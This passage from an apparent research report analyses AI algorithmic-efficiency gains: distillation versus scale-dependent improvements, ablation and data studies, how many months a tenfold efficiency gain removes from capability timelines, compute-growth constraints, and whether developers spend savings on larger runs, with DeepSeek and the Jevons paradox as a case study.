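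Suppose a teacher model took 10^26 FLOP to train and its student took 10^24. The student's developer reached almost the same capability with 1% of the compute, which would appear as a hundredfold gain on a chart of catch-up progress. But the two runs together used 1.01 × 10^26 FLOP, and a developer who wanted that capability before the teacher existed would still have needed 10^26 FLOP.

Distillation therefore doesn't improve the best models by itself. It also can't eliminate the followers' lag, because they can't start until they have access to the teacher's outputs. The leaders may still benefit indirectly, because a laboratory that serves customers with a small model distilled from its largest one needs fewer chips for inference and can use the rest for training or research.

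A smaller model isn't necessarily cheaper to train, though, because developers often train small models on extra text to reduce inference costs. Epoch AI's *Frontier language models have become much smaller* gives the example of Meta's Llama 3 70B, which is the same size as Llama 2 70B but took more compute to train.

### Gains that grow with compute

Many methods don't need a teacher model, so in principle the leaders can use them too. How much the leaders benefit then depends on how the saving changes with the size of the training run. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* has the most direct evidence on this. It starts from Ho and colleagues' estimate that language models became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023, and investigates which inventions were responsible.

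They began with ablations, which means replacing one part of a modern system with its older equivalent and measuring the damage. Their test model was a Transformer with just 3.6 million parameters. Most of the effects were small:

- A newer activation function, the simple formula applied inside each layer, saved 1.17×.
- A newer way of telling the model where each token stands in the text saved 1.44×.
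- Moving the step that keeps numbers inside the network at a stable size, so that it comes before each layer's main calculation and not after it, saved 1.87×. Simplifying that step saved only 1.09×.
- The Adam optimizer, which sets how far to adjust each parameter, saved 1.67× over the older method.
- Different schedules for the size of the adjustments changed efficiency by less than 5%.

The savings also didn't multiply. When the team reverted four of the components together, the loss was 1.33×, whereas multiplying their individual losses would give 3.55×. The researchers compare reverting a component to putting a Model T engine into a modern car. The engine would perform worse than it did in the Model T because the rest of the car wasn't built for it, so the test would exaggerate how much engines have improved.

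All the tested changes together, including the move to the Transformer, came to 7.9×. The team multiplied this by rough figures from other research: 2× for mixture-of-experts designs, 3× for better datasets and 1.6× for better ways of splitting text into tokens. The total was about 76×, far below 22,000×.

Much of the missing progress appeared when they varied model size. They compared Transformers with LSTMs (long short-term memory networks), an older design that reads text one token at a time and carries a running summary forward. At a loss of 5.3, which their Transformers reached with about 10^15 FLOP, the modern Transformer was 7.9× as efficient as the LSTM. At a lower loss, which takes more compute to reach, it was 29× as efficient.

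The fitted curves explain why. For both designs, the part of the loss that training can remove falls as a power of compute C. The exponent is −0.093 for the modern Transformer and −0.067 for the LSTM:

Transformer: L − 1.9 = 86.2 × C^−0.093

LSTM: L − 1.9 = 39.7 × C^−0.067

Setting the two losses equal gives the compute the LSTM would need to match the Transformer. It rises as the Transformer's compute, C, to the power 0.093/0.067, or about 1.39. The saving is the ratio of the two amounts of compute, so it rises as C^0.39. Each tenfold increase in C therefore multiplies the saving by 10^0.39, or about 2.4, even if nobody invents anything new.

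The other gain that grew with compute came from dividing compute differently between model size and training data. In 2020 Kaplan's team recommended using most of any extra compute for a bigger model. With ten times the compute, a developer following that advice would make the model 5.4 times as large and train it on 1.9 times as much text. The 2022 "Chinchilla" scaling law, from a DeepMind team, implies a model 2.8 times as large and 3.5 times as much text.

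This correction hardly matters at small scales. The formula in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* implies that it reduces the compute needed by a factor of about 1.2 at 10^20 FLOP and 3.7 at 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, the compute budget the study uses for 2023. At 10^24 FLOP, the factor would be nearly 18.

The researchers then extrapolated all their results to the 2023 budget. The Transformer accounts for 352×, the Chinchilla correction for 3.7×, and the improvements that don't depend on scale for 2.6×. These multiply to 3,360×, allowing for rounding. The first two, which do depend on scale, make up 88% of the total in logarithmic terms.

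So large developers benefited far more from this decade of research than small ones. At around 10^16 FLOP, the total gain may have been only 20×, less than the 32× that the researchers attribute to ten years of Moore's law, the steady improvement in chips. Such gains are almost the opposite of distillation, because they are largest for whoever trains the largest models. A smaller developer using the same method gets only part of the benefit until it can afford more compute.

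### One series of models, two rates of progress

When a gain depends on scale, the measured rate of progress also depends on which older method is the baseline. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* describes a hypothetical series of mixture-of-experts Transformers, all built the same way and each trained with more compute than the one before. Their efficiency rises by about 63% a year relative to LSTMs, but they are always twice as efficient as ordinary Transformers, so the rate against that baseline is zero.

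Both numbers are correct. Given the exponents above, compute growth of about 3.5× a year is enough to produce the whole 63% without any new method. Byrnes attributed much of the fast rate in the 2024 study to this effect.

The choice of baseline doesn't matter as long as it is used consistently. Effective compute grows faster when measured in LSTM terms, but each order of magnitude adds less capability because the LSTM's curve is flatter. Taking the 63% from the LSTM comparison and then assuming that each order of magnitude adds as much capability as it does for a Transformer would count part of the Transformer's advantage twice.

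### How much weight small experiments can bear

The exact total of 3,360× deserves little confidence. The Transformers in the scaling experiments had at most about 29 million parameters, and the final experiments took three days on eight chips of a type Nvidia introduced in 2017. The extrapolation to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP spans several orders of magnitude of compute in which the team trained no models.

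A small error in the exponents can change the total a great deal over that distance. The researchers raised and lowered the difference between the Transformer and LSTM exponents by 25%. When they kept the loss at 10^16 FLOP fixed at its measured value, the total ranged from 485× to 35,860×, a more than seventyfold spread. When they kept the power law's coefficient fixed instead, it ranged from 17× to 2.16 million×, but this test is unreasonably harsh because it also changes the losses they measured.

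The comparison may also be unfair to LSTMs, because researchers have spent years learning how to scale up Transformers and hardly any time doing so for LSTMs. With better settings at each size, the LSTM's curve might be steeper and the gap smaller. The team admits this, and notes that people long thought one older optimizer was much worse for Transformers until others found settings that made it perform almost as well.

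The broad pattern is more secure, because the Transformer and the Chinchilla correction made up most of the measured progress in every version of the sensitivity analysis. The true share of scale-dependent gains could be higher, since the study treats the gain from mixture-of-experts designs as a constant 2×. *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, an August 2026 article from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, cites one paper that estimated a 7× gain at 10^22 FLOP and another that estimated 20× at 10^20 FLOP. The estimates differ, but in both papers the gain grows with compute.

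No comparable measurement exists for reinforcement learning, which has produced some of the largest recent improvements. Forethought thinks the benefits of this training probably grow with scale too. It rewards a model for correct solutions, so a model that almost never finds one has little to learn from. Several studies have found that small models stop improving at a much lower level than large ones. Forethought calls this evidence suggestive but not conclusive, which seems fair.

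A method whose value grows with compute is also easy to overlook. It might save no compute in a small test, or even make a small model slightly worse, and still be valuable in a run ten thousand times larger. A laboratory limited to small experiments may well discard it.

### Better data

None of the experiments above varied the training data, though better data may account for much of the progress. In September 2026, researchers tested this by taking one public training recipe (model design, optimizer and settings) and one public dataset for each year from 2019 to 2025. They trained small models with different combinations of recipe and dataset, using up to 10^19 FLOP, and scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks.

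At 10^19 FLOP, switching from the 2019 dataset to the 2025 one cut the compute needed by about 12×, and switching recipes over the same period cut it by about 3.7×. Using both the newest data and the newest recipe improved efficiency by 1.57× a year, or roughly 15× over the six years. As in the ablations, this was less than the product of the separate gains, which would be 44×.

The oldest dataset contained about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and voted for. The newest one draws on a far larger part of the web, filtered by a program trained to predict which text will improve a model. This filtering plausibly helps small models most, because they can store only so much and bad text wastes some of that capacity. A very large model has room for mediocre text as well, and strict filtering may leave so little data that the model has to train on the same pages dozens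 of times.

There is some direct evidence for this worry. According to Forethought, *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* claims that filtering helps at low compute but less and less as compute rises, and that with enough compute it's best not to filter at all. If so, part of the 12× saving would be available to a university group but not to a laboratory training at 10^26 FLOP.

Tests on small models may also understate the benefit of better training recipes. Much work on model design and engineering has gone into making large runs possible, by keeping training stable, fitting the model into memory, and coordinating many thousands of chips. An invention of this kind may show no saving in a test that compares operations at 10^19 FLOP, even though frontier models might be impossible to train without it.

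Some people who train language models nevertheless believe that data has mattered far more than algorithms, even at the frontier. They point to models such as Alibaba's Qwen3, which has nearly the same design and training set-up as Meta's Llama 2 from 2023 but does vastly better on benchmarks. Qwen3 was trained on enormous amounts of mathematics, code and question-and-answer text, much of it written by other models to resemble the tasks developers care about, while Llama 2 was trained mostly on ordinary web pages. Leading laboratories also pay heavily for such material, including worked answers from doctors and scientists, and imitation websites for training models to use a computer.

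This argument rests more on experience than on controlled tests, and nobody has published the obvious experiment of training a frontier-sized model of the old design on the new data. If the argument is right, it also changes what an efficiency gain means, because a model trained on thousands of problems resembling a benchmark will need much less compute to do well on it but may be no better at things nobody thought to include. Llama 2, for example, might well answer questions about obscure internet forums from 2008 better than such a model.

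Data gains therefore differ in whom they help most. Filtering a fixed collection of web pages probably helps followers more than leaders. New expert-written problems and practice environments can improve the best models, at least on the tasks they cover, and the leaders have the most money to spend on them.

### How to judge an announced tenfold saving

When a start-up announces that it can train a model with a tenth of the usual compute, the first question is whether its method used another model's outputs. If a stronger model supplied the answers, the saving applies to reaching that model's level and is weak evidence about the compute needed to go beyond it. One test is whether the start-up could have trained its model if no other model had yet reached that level. If it couldn't, the saving is a catch-up gain.

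If the method needs no teacher, the next thing to check is the baseline. The start-up might have compared its method with a recipe from 2019, or with a model whose developer was known to be wasteful. If 4× of the tenfold saving comes from techniques the leading laboratories already use, they could gain at most 2.5×. They would gain less if the new technique overlaps with their own, which the ablations suggest is common.

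Then one needs to measure the remaining saving at several scales, because a single measurement can't show whether it shrinks or grows with compute. If the saving is 2.5× at 10^19 FLOP, 2.2× at 10^20 and 1.9× at 10^21, it shrinks by about an eighth with each tenfold increase in compute and, on that trend, would disappear by 10^26. If it instead rises from 2.5× to 3× to 3.6× over the same range, it grows by a fifth each time and would reach about 9× at 10^26.

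Extending a line through three points by five orders of magnitude is risky, and the range of 485× to 35,860× for the total gain up to 2023 shows how wrong the answer could be. The best evidence that a gain would improve the best models is a saving that holds up in a training run close in size to the leaders' own, on tasks the developer didn't train for. Hardly anyone outside the largest laboratories can afford that test, and those laboratories rarely publish the results.

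## How many months does a tenfold gain take off a timeline?

Suppose a new training method passes those tests, and the leading laboratories get the full factor of ten in their largest runs. If training compute and efficiency keep growing at about their recent rates, later capabilities arrive roughly seven to ten months sooner. The method saves so little time because the laboratories were already on course to gain another factor of ten in effective compute within a year.

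### The time saved by a one-off gain

Let E₀ be the effective compute of today's largest training run and E* the effective compute that some future capability needs. Training compute grows by gC orders of magnitude a year and algorithmic efficiency by gA. The two multiply, so their orders of magnitude add:

years to wait = log₁₀(E*/E₀) / (gC + gA)

A one-off gain of factor k multiplies effective compute by k at once. The remaining distance shrinks by log₁₀(k) orders of magnitude, so the wait shrinks by:

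years saved = log₁₀(k) / (gC + gA)

E* has dropped out, so two forecasters who agree on the growth rates will agree on how many months the gain saves, even if their estimates of what AGI needs differ by many orders of magnitude. The exception is a capability so close that the gain puts it within reach immediately, in which case the gain saves only the remaining wait.

Growth of 5× a year is 0.70 orders of magnitude, and growth of 3× is 0.48. Together they add up to 1.18 orders of magnitude a year, so a tenfold gain takes 1/1.18 = 0.85 years, or about ten months, off the timeline. The table shows other combinations, using both ends of the central range for efficiency growth. These figures were calculated from the formula for this report and are not published forecasts.

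| Growth in training compute | Efficiency grows 3× a year | Efficiency grows 10× a year |
|---|---|---|
| 5× a year | 10 months | 7 months |
| 3.5× a year | 12 months | 8 months |
| 2.5× a year | 14 months | 9 months |
| None | 25 months | 12 months |

A one-time gain shortens a timeline less when effective compute is already growing faster. If effective compute grew only 1.5× a year, a tenfold gain would equal almost six years of growth.

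Published estimates of the total rate give similar answers. *From AGI to ASI* uses tenfold yearly growth, at which a tenfold gain takes 12 months off a timeline. Redwood Research's *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025) multiplies 3.5× for compute by 4.5× for algorithms to get about 16× a year, at which the same gain takes off about ten months.

### How fast training compute is growing

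The 5× figure comes from Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), which tracks the compute used to train frontier language models. That compute has grown about 10,000-fold since 2020. Epoch AI gives a 90% interval of 4× to 6× a year for the growth rate, and using either limit instead of 5× changes the ten-month figure by less than a month. For AI models in general, Epoch AI finds that training compute has grown 4.4× a year since 2010, mostly because developers spent more.

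It's harder to tell whether the largest runs are still growing that fast. Developers of closed models have disclosed little since early 2025, and in mid-2026 the largest run on public record was still Grok 4, from 2025, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Someone has quite possibly trained a bigger model without disclosing it. But Anson Ho of Epoch AI wrote in February 2026 that capabilities had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute.

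In May 2025, Redwood Research, a non-profit that works on AI safety, already expected slower growth of about 3.5× a year. It got this figure by multiplying the growth in spending (about 2.6× a year) by the growth in operations per dollar (about 1.35×). This is lower than the longer trend of 5× a year partly because training runs can't keep getting longer. Epoch AI estimates that their duration has grown about 1.4× a year since 2020. It also cites economic reasons against runs longer than about nine months, and expects frontier runs to reach that limit around 2027, with an interval from 2025 to 2029. Once duration stops growing, the 5× trend falls to about 3.6× (5 divided by 1.4), unless developers make up the difference with more chips.

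### Why the growth will probably slow

The leading laboratories' computing power has been growing faster than the world's supply. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI's computing power rose about 17-fold, from the equivalent of 103,000 Nvidia H100 chips at the end of 2023 to 1.7 million at the end of 2025. That is roughly 4× a year, while the world's stock of AI computing power grew about 3× in 2025.

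A company's compute can grow faster than the world's only if its share of the total rises. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15% to 20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. If they start at 20% and keep growing by 4× a year while the world's total grows by 3×, they will have 40% after two and a half years and about 80% within five. To continue at 4× after that, the industry would have to more than double its capital spending every year, from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. Epoch AI thinks this would be feasible only if AI were already speeding up economic growth dramatically. It doesn't predict that growth will stop, though, since even flat spending adds chips each year and the chips keep improving.

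Growth in the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has already slowed, from roughly 6× in 2023 to about 2.5× a year since 2024. Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown, but they aren't statistically significant and might only reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) also uses an average growth rate of 2.5× a year for training compute over the coming decade, which would make 10,000× in total.

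Construction takes longer as projects get bigger. In 2025, Epoch AI estimated these delays between committing the money and having the compute:

- A developer can rent a few thousand chips almost immediately.
- Buying tens of thousands takes about half a year.
- A new data centre for about $3 billion of computing takes one to two years.
- Investment on the scale of $300 billion would need new chip factories, which take four to five years.

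Its best guess was that each tenfold increase in a laboratory's compute adds about a year to the delay. Investors want to see what one round of spending earns before they pay for the next, so longer delays also slow the growth in compute. On the trend at the time, OpenAI would have had a trillion dollars' worth of compute around 2030, but with the growing delays it would take until about 2035.

Some projects go much faster. xAI finished the first phase of its Colossus data centre in 122 days. Epoch AI thought the largest training runs could keep growing 5× a year for another one or two years if laboratories gave those runs a bigger share of their compute. Laboratories had room to do this, because in 2024 most of OpenAI's research compute went to experiments, not final training runs.

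Plans for the biggest sites also suggest slower growth. Epoch AI found in June 2026 that the record for computing power at a single site had doubled every seven months since August 2024. The largest known site now has the equivalent of 1.5 million H100s, and Meta expects its Hyperion site to have 3.7 million by January 2028. That is about 2.5 times as much after about 14 months, compared with four times as much on the earlier trend. A developer can use more computing power than a single site has by spreading one training run over several sites.

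Chip supply is also a constraint. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, manufactures most advanced AI chips, and its chief executive, C.C. Wei, said at its 2026 shareholders' meeting that supply would trail AI demand for several years, according to Financial Express' *AI demand could outstrip chip supply for ‘years’, TSMC CEO warns*. So far AI companies have been able to take production lines from other customers. The Decoder's *AI chips are pushing everything else off TSMC's most advanced production lines* cites an estimate by the analysis firm SemiAnalysis that AI accounts for just under 60% of the output of TSMC's N3 process in 2026 and will account for 86% in 2027. At 86%, other customers would have little capacity left to take, so further growth on that process would have to come from new factories or better chips.

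Memory may be even scarcer. Maruccia's *Chipmakers on track to meet only 60% of AI memory demand* reports analysts' estimates that supply of the fast memory used in AI chips will cover only about 60% of demand at the end of 2027. But Chiang's (2026) *Memory shortage to ease in 2027 before chip growth hits 2029 wall* reports that the consultancy Sigmaintell expects the shortage in the wider memory market to ease significantly in 2027, with a possible downturn in 2029 as demand for AI changes.

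Growth in frontier training compute will therefore probably fall from 5× a year towards 2.5× or 3× around the end of the decade. Redwood Research also guessed that this slowdown would come in 2029, and expected AI progress to slow perhaps two or three years later.

### A gain is worth more if the trend slows

When growth rates change over time, the formula should use the growth rate around the date when the capability would have arrived, not today's rate. A tenfold gain saves the time that the trend would have taken to cover the last order of magnitude before E*.

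A slowdown in compute may also slow the growth of efficiency, because researchers need compute to test their ideas. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, build this into a model. They measure capability by the time horizon that METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, uses. This is the length of software task, in the time a skilled person would need, that an AI agent completes half the time. In their model, the horizon depends on training compute C multiplied by algorithmic efficiency A. Efficiency improves according to a standard equation from the economics of research:

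dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

E is the compute spent on experiments. β reflects how much harder new ideas become to find as efficiency rises, and λ reflects how strongly progress responds to extra experiments. If experimental compute grows at a steady rate gE, efficiency eventually grows at (λ/β) × gE. Halving the growth rate of all research compute therefore eventually halves the growth rate of efficiency.

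Annual growth of 5× for compute and 3× for efficiency implies a λ/β of about 0.68. If compute growth then fell to 2.5× a year, efficiency growth would drop to about 1.9× a year, and a tenfold gain would take 18 months off the timeline instead of the 14 in the table. If compute stopped growing, efficiency growth would gradually fade too. The table's 25 months for that case is a minimum, because it assumes that efficiency still triples every year.

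If effective compute grows at the present 1.18 orders of magnitude a year until the end of 2028 and at the slower rate after that, a tenfold gain today makes a capability arrive ten months sooner if it is two orders of magnitude away and 18 months sooner if it is six.

Whitfill and colleagues also find that a slowdown delays distant milestones more. When they applied their model to OpenAI's projections of its spending, the estimated date for AI agents that complete month-long tasks 50% of the time moved from 2029 to 2033, and the date for completing them 80% of the time was delayed by seven years.

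Their model leaves out researchers, human or artificial, so it assumes that AI systems don't speed up their own development. When they added the growth of OpenAI's staff to a rough version of the calculation, halving compute growth slowed the time horizon's growth by about 45%, so including staff growth made little difference to the result.

### Expected gains, surprises and lasting changes

A forecaster who assumes efficiency will triple every year already expects a tenfold gain every 2.1 years. If a laboratory announces in late 2026 that it can train a model with a tenth of the compute its 2024 methods needed, that gain matches the trend, so the forecaster has no reason to change any dates.

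Only the part of an efficiency gain that exceeds the expected trend shortens a timeline. Suppose efficiency rises tenfold in a year when the forecaster expected it to triple. The unexpected part is a factor of 3.3, about half an order of magnitude, and it brings later capabilities forward by five months. Saving the full ten months would require a tenfold gain on top of the expected threefold one.

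A gain can also come from a method that other laboratories would have found later anyway. If they would have found it two years later, effective compute is higher than expected for two years and then returns to its old path. Capabilities that would have arrived during those two years come sooner, but anything later arrives on the same date, unless having the method early helped researchers find others.

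Unlike a single tenfold gain, a lasting rise in the rate of efficiency growth saves more time the further away a capability is. Suppose efficiency starts to grow 10× a year instead of 3×, while compute continues to grow 5× a year. A capability six orders of magnitude away then takes 3.5 years instead of 5.1. One twelve orders away takes 7.1 years instead of 10.2, while one two orders away arrives only six months sooner. At these rates, the faster growth saves more time than a single tenfold gain for any capability more than about three orders of magnitude away.

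Early on, it can be hard to tell a one-off gain from a lasting increase in the rate of progress, because a single tenfold surprise raises effective compute to the same level as nearly two years at the faster rate would. Someone who mistakes the one-off gain for a lasting increase will take 19 months off the date of a capability six orders of magnitude away, when the correct figure is 10 months.

### When nobody knows how much compute is enough

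Forecasters don't know E*, so a careful one spreads probability over many values. Let F(x) be the probability that the capability needs at most x orders of magnitude more effective compute than today's largest run. If effective compute grows by g orders of magnitude a year, the chance that the capability arrives within t years is F(g × t). A surprise k-fold gain raises that chance to F(g × t + log₁₀ k). The increase is the probability that the forecaster had placed on the range between g × t and g × t + log₁₀ k, which is one order of magnitude wide if k is ten.

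The forecaster in this invented example gives a 70% chance that a millionfold increase in effective compute would be enough. The dates are based on 5× growth in compute and 3× growth in efficiency.

| Increase in effective compute needed | Probability | Trend covers this range by |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 10× | 5% | 10 months |
| 10× to 100× | 10% | 20 months |
| 100× to 1,000× | 15% | 31 months |
| 1,000× to 10,000× | 15% | 41 months |
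| 10,000× to 100,000× | 15% | 51 months |
| 100,000× to 1,000,000× | 10% | 61 months |
| More than that, or no amount is enough | 30% | Later or never |

Before the gain, the chance of seeing the capability within 41 months is the sum of the first four rows, or 45%. A surprise tenfold gain adds the fifth row, which raises that chance to 60%. The chance within ten months rises from 5% to 15%. The median date moves from 44 months away to 34, as the simple formula predicts, but no probability in the table rises by more than 15 percentage points, and the 30% in the last row doesn't change.

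The same gain would matter far more to someone nearly sure of E*. Someone who put a 60% probability on E* being between 10,000× and 100,000× would have to raise their probability for the next 41 months by 60 percentage points.

A full-sized run with the new method also tests the forecast. If the capability doesn't appear, the forecaster can rule out the first row and scale up the others to make up for the missing 5%. The chance of seeing the capability within 41 months then falls slightly, from 60% to 58%.

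### Where the formula can go wrong

All of this assumes that capability depends on effective compute, whether it comes from more chips or better methods. Whitfill and his co-authors tested part of this assumption on the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 models. Within each family, the training methods are almost the same and only the compute varies. When they plotted time horizon against compute on logarithmic scales, a single slope for both families explained 91% of the variation within each combination of family and benchmark, and 95% after they adjusted for models with a poor balance of size and data. They don't consider this decisive, because it comes from only two families and the line shows some signs of flattening at high compute.

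Their slope provides a check on the ten-month figure without separate estimates of gC and gA. It is about 0.45, so ten times the effective compute multiplies the time horizon by 10^0.45, or about 2.8. From 2019 to 2025 the horizon doubled every seven months, and at that pace it takes between ten and eleven months to grow 2.8-fold. If it doubled every four months, a tenfold gain would take only about six months off the timeline.

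If the line does flatten at high compute, each tenfold increase in compute brings a smaller improvement, so difficult capabilities would be further away. At constant growth rates, a one-off gain would still save the same amount of time, because the saving doesn't depend on how far away the capability is.

A more serious problem is that better methods don't improve everything equally. Redwood Research notes that recent algorithmic gains were very large in mathematics and competitive programming but seemed to carry over less well to other work, so the factor k depends on the capability. A method might give a 10× gain for competition mathematics and only 2× for running a long software project, which would bring the first forward by ten months and the second by three.

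The value of k in the formula should also come from the largest training runs rather than a laboratory's small experiments. If a tenfold saving shrinks to threefold at that scale, it shortens the timeline by five months. A tenfold saving from distillation doesn't shorten it at all, because k is 1 at the frontier.

The calculation holds compute spending on its old path, but developers may well respond to cheaper training by spending more or less. Faster progress could also make training runs smaller, even with the same number of chips. Developers can't easily add new methods to a run that is under way, so a long run misses more improvements when methods improve quickly. Redwood Research expects somewhat shorter runs for this reason. Cutting a run from six months to four uses a third less compute, which would cancel about two months of the ten.

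Finally, something other than compute may be holding progress back. In May 2025, Redwood Research believed that the supply of good practice environments limited how much reinforcement learning a developer could usefully do. In these environments, a model attempts tasks and is rewarded for success. If people have to build them by hand, making training ten times cheaper doesn't produce more of them.

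A capability that needs both compute and environments arrives when the slower of the two is ready. Suppose the compute would be ready in four years and the environments in three and a half. A tenfold gain brings the compute forward by ten months, but the capability arrives only six months sooner. If the environments would take five years, the gain doesn't change the arrival date.

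## Do developers spend the savings on larger training runs?

A tenfold gain in training efficiency brings later capabilities forward by seven to ten months only if developers still spend as much on training as they had planned. Suppose a laboratory has budgeted $500 million for a training run and then finds a method that is ten times as efficient. It could train the planned model for $50 million and save the rest, which would not advance the frontier of AI capabilities. It could spend the full $500 million and get a better model. It might even raise the budget to $1.5 billion because training now offers better value.

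### From a lower price to months saved

Economists describe this kind of choice with the price elasticity of demand, which measures how strongly buyers respond to a change in price. The good here is effective compute. A tenfold efficiency gain cuts its price to a tenth, even though chips cost as much as before, because each operation now does the work of ten. If the elasticity has a constant value e, the amount that developers buy is proportional to price^(−e). After a tenfold fall in price:

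effective compute rises by a factor of 10^e

spending changes by a factor of 10^e / 10 = 10^(e−1)

Developers therefore gain e orders of magnitude of effective compute instead of the one assumed in the months-saved formula, so the time saved is e times as long. The table uses the ten-month figure, which assumes that training compute grows 5× a year and efficiency 3×.

| e | Effective compute in the largest runs | Spending on those runs | Months saved |
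|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Unchanged | Falls to a tenth | 0 |
| 0.5 | Rises 3.2× | Falls to about a third | 5 |
| 1 | Rises 10× | Unchanged | 10 |
| 1.5 | Rises 32× | Rises 3.2× | 15 |

A chip maker cares whether e is above or below 1, because that determines whether developers buy more chips or fewer. But any value above 0 shortens the timeline. At e = 0.5, developers would need about two thirds fewer chips for their largest runs, and new capabilities would still arrive five months sooner.

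In the short run, while the stock of chips is fixed, e can't exceed 1. Laboratories that already keep their chips busy can't carry out more operations than before, so a tenfold gain gives them at most ten times the effective compute. A laboratory could enlarge one run further by taking chips from its experiments or its customers, but the limit still applies to its total computing. Reaching e = 1.5 would take about three times as many chips, which could mean waiting one to two years for new data centres. If chip factories are already at full capacity, some of the extra spending will only raise chip prices.

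### DeepSeek and the Jevons paradox

Investors had to make a quick, implicit guess at the value of e in January 2025. A few weeks earlier, DeepSeek had released V3, a language model with 671 billion parameters, only 37 billion of them active for each token. According to *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), the company trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the 6 × N × D rule puts pretraining at roughly 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Pretraining took less than two months on 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips. At an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour, the full training cost $5.6 million, excluding earlier research and test runs.

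Matthew Barnett wrote for Epoch AI that DeepSeek-V3 performed at least as well as Meta's Llama 3 405B with about a tenth of the training compute. Some of the difference may come from Meta wasting compute, since a commenter on MIRI's estimate had singled out the Llama model as inefficient.

The public took notice only when DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model built on V3. *DeepSeek caused a $600 billion freakout* (Kahn, 2025) reported that Nvidia's shares fell almost 17% on 27 January, wiping out nearly $600 billion in market value. Some commentators expected companies that could train good models on so few chips to buy fewer of them, which amounted to assuming that e was below 1.

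Satya Nadella, the head of Microsoft, replied the same day with "Jevons paradox strikes again!" and predicted that people would use far more AI as it became cheaper. Pat Gelsinger, a former head of Intel, also thought the market was wrong. According to Fortune (2025), analysts at Bank of America made a similar argument the next day.

The Kent Clark Center's *Coal, AI & Jevons* (2025) explains the reference. In 1865 the economist William Stanley Jevons pointed out that Britain was burning more coal even though steam engines had become more efficient. Cheaper power had attracted enough new uses to more than cancel the saving. That requires e to be above 1, which is not true of many goods. The Center considers it questionable at best that demand for AI will respond so strongly. It also notes that the idea is convenient for large technology companies, whose share prices depend on people buying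 a lot more AI.

### Barnett's argument that spending will rise

Barnett agrees with Nadella's conclusion but thinks the coal analogy supports it poorly. Most studies of modern energy markets find that efficiency gains reduce total energy use, because the extra demand is too small to cancel the saving. Results vary in other markets. More efficient use of water has often led people to use more of it, while owners of more fuel-efficient cars mostly spend less on fuel. We can't tell from coal in 1865 which of these markets AI will resemble.

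He prefers to ask how easily AI can replace other things people pay for, which economists call the elasticity of substitution. If AI is a good replacement for, say, office work, a lower price will shift money from wages to AI, and AI's share of the economy will grow. If AI is mainly useful alongside other things, a lower price leaves more money to spend on those. The threshold between these cases is again 1. In the standard model, this elasticity is nearly equal to e while AI is only a small part of the economy.

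The history of computing shows that the elasticity of demand can change. Barnett cites the economist William Nordhaus, who found that the cost of computation fell more than a trillionfold between 1945 and 2006, after inflation. Spending on computers rose from almost nothing in 1959 to about 1% of GDP in 2000. It fell after the dot-com crash and was about 0.6% when Barnett wrote, although computation had continued to get cheaper. He infers that demand was elastic until about 2000 and has been inelastic since. One explanation is that the market filled up, because people who own a smartphone get little out of a second one.

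AI still looks like computing before 2000. Spending on AI compute has risen more than a thousandfold during the deep learning era, even as methods have become much more efficient. Barnett attributes this partly to the performance effect, in which a better method makes each large run more rewarding, and partly to cheaper AI being able to replace more human work. He expects V3's main innovations to work at much larger scales too, so they give leading developers a reason to train bigger models, which distillation mostly doesn't.

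His prediction depends on AI not saturating its market. If progress stalls near the level of today's chatbots, nearly everyone will eventually have one that is good enough, and a method that halves the compute needed will roughly halve spending. But if AI becomes able to do most jobs, companies could spend as much on it as they now spend on wages. Wages are about 60% of US GDP, a hundred times the share that goes to computing hardware.

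*Efficiency Will Not Lead to Sustainable Reasoning AI* (2025) claims that reasoning models have no natural saturation point, because more computation can always buy a longer chain of thought or another round of corrections. That seems too strong, because customers often don't find the better answer worth paying for. In *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) found that programmers tend to choose models close to the best available, whereas people who want translation or role-play mostly use much weaker ones.

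Barnett's argument also has a gap when applied to timelines. He predicts total spending on AI compute, which would increase most after AI can replace workers. A forecast of when AI will reach that point depends on what developers spend before then, while investors are still funding a technology that doesn't exist yet.

### Amodei's account

Dario Amodei, who runs one of the companies that make these decisions, writes in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that laboratories constantly find improvements that work like extra compute. Most are small, around 1.2×, some are about 2×, and occasionally one is about 10×. By his account, if a 2× improvement means that a $5 million run can do what a $10 million run did before, the company puts the whole gain into a smarter model instead of saving the other $5 million, and money is the only limit on how far it goes.

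So Amodei thinks e is at least 1. He expects it to be higher, writing that such improvements typically lead companies to spend more on training. He predicted that laboratories would apply DeepSeek's methods to the multi-billion-dollar runs they were already planning, and would still spend as much on them.

He also saw little reason for surprise. If the cost of a given capability falls about 4× a year, a model at the end of 2024 should cost roughly a quarter as much as an equally good American model from a year earlier. He judged V3 to be worse than those models by a factor of about 2 in compute, so a cost 8× lower would have been normal. On that reading, forecasters had already counted the progress that V3 represented and had no reason to change their dates.

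Amodei's third point is that DeepSeek reportedly had about 50,000 chips of the H100's generation, worth around $1 billion, although he couldn't confirm this. That many chips could in principle supply all the chip-hours for V3's training in a little over two days. He writes that AI companies use their extra chips to develop ideas, and sometimes to train larger models that aren't ready for release.

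He knows far better than most commentators how a laboratory decides what to spend. But he also competed with DeepSeek and was arguing for limits on chip sales to China, which would matter less if developers needed fewer chips. His account is good evidence of what Anthropic intended but weaker evidence of what the whole industry would do.

### What happened to spending

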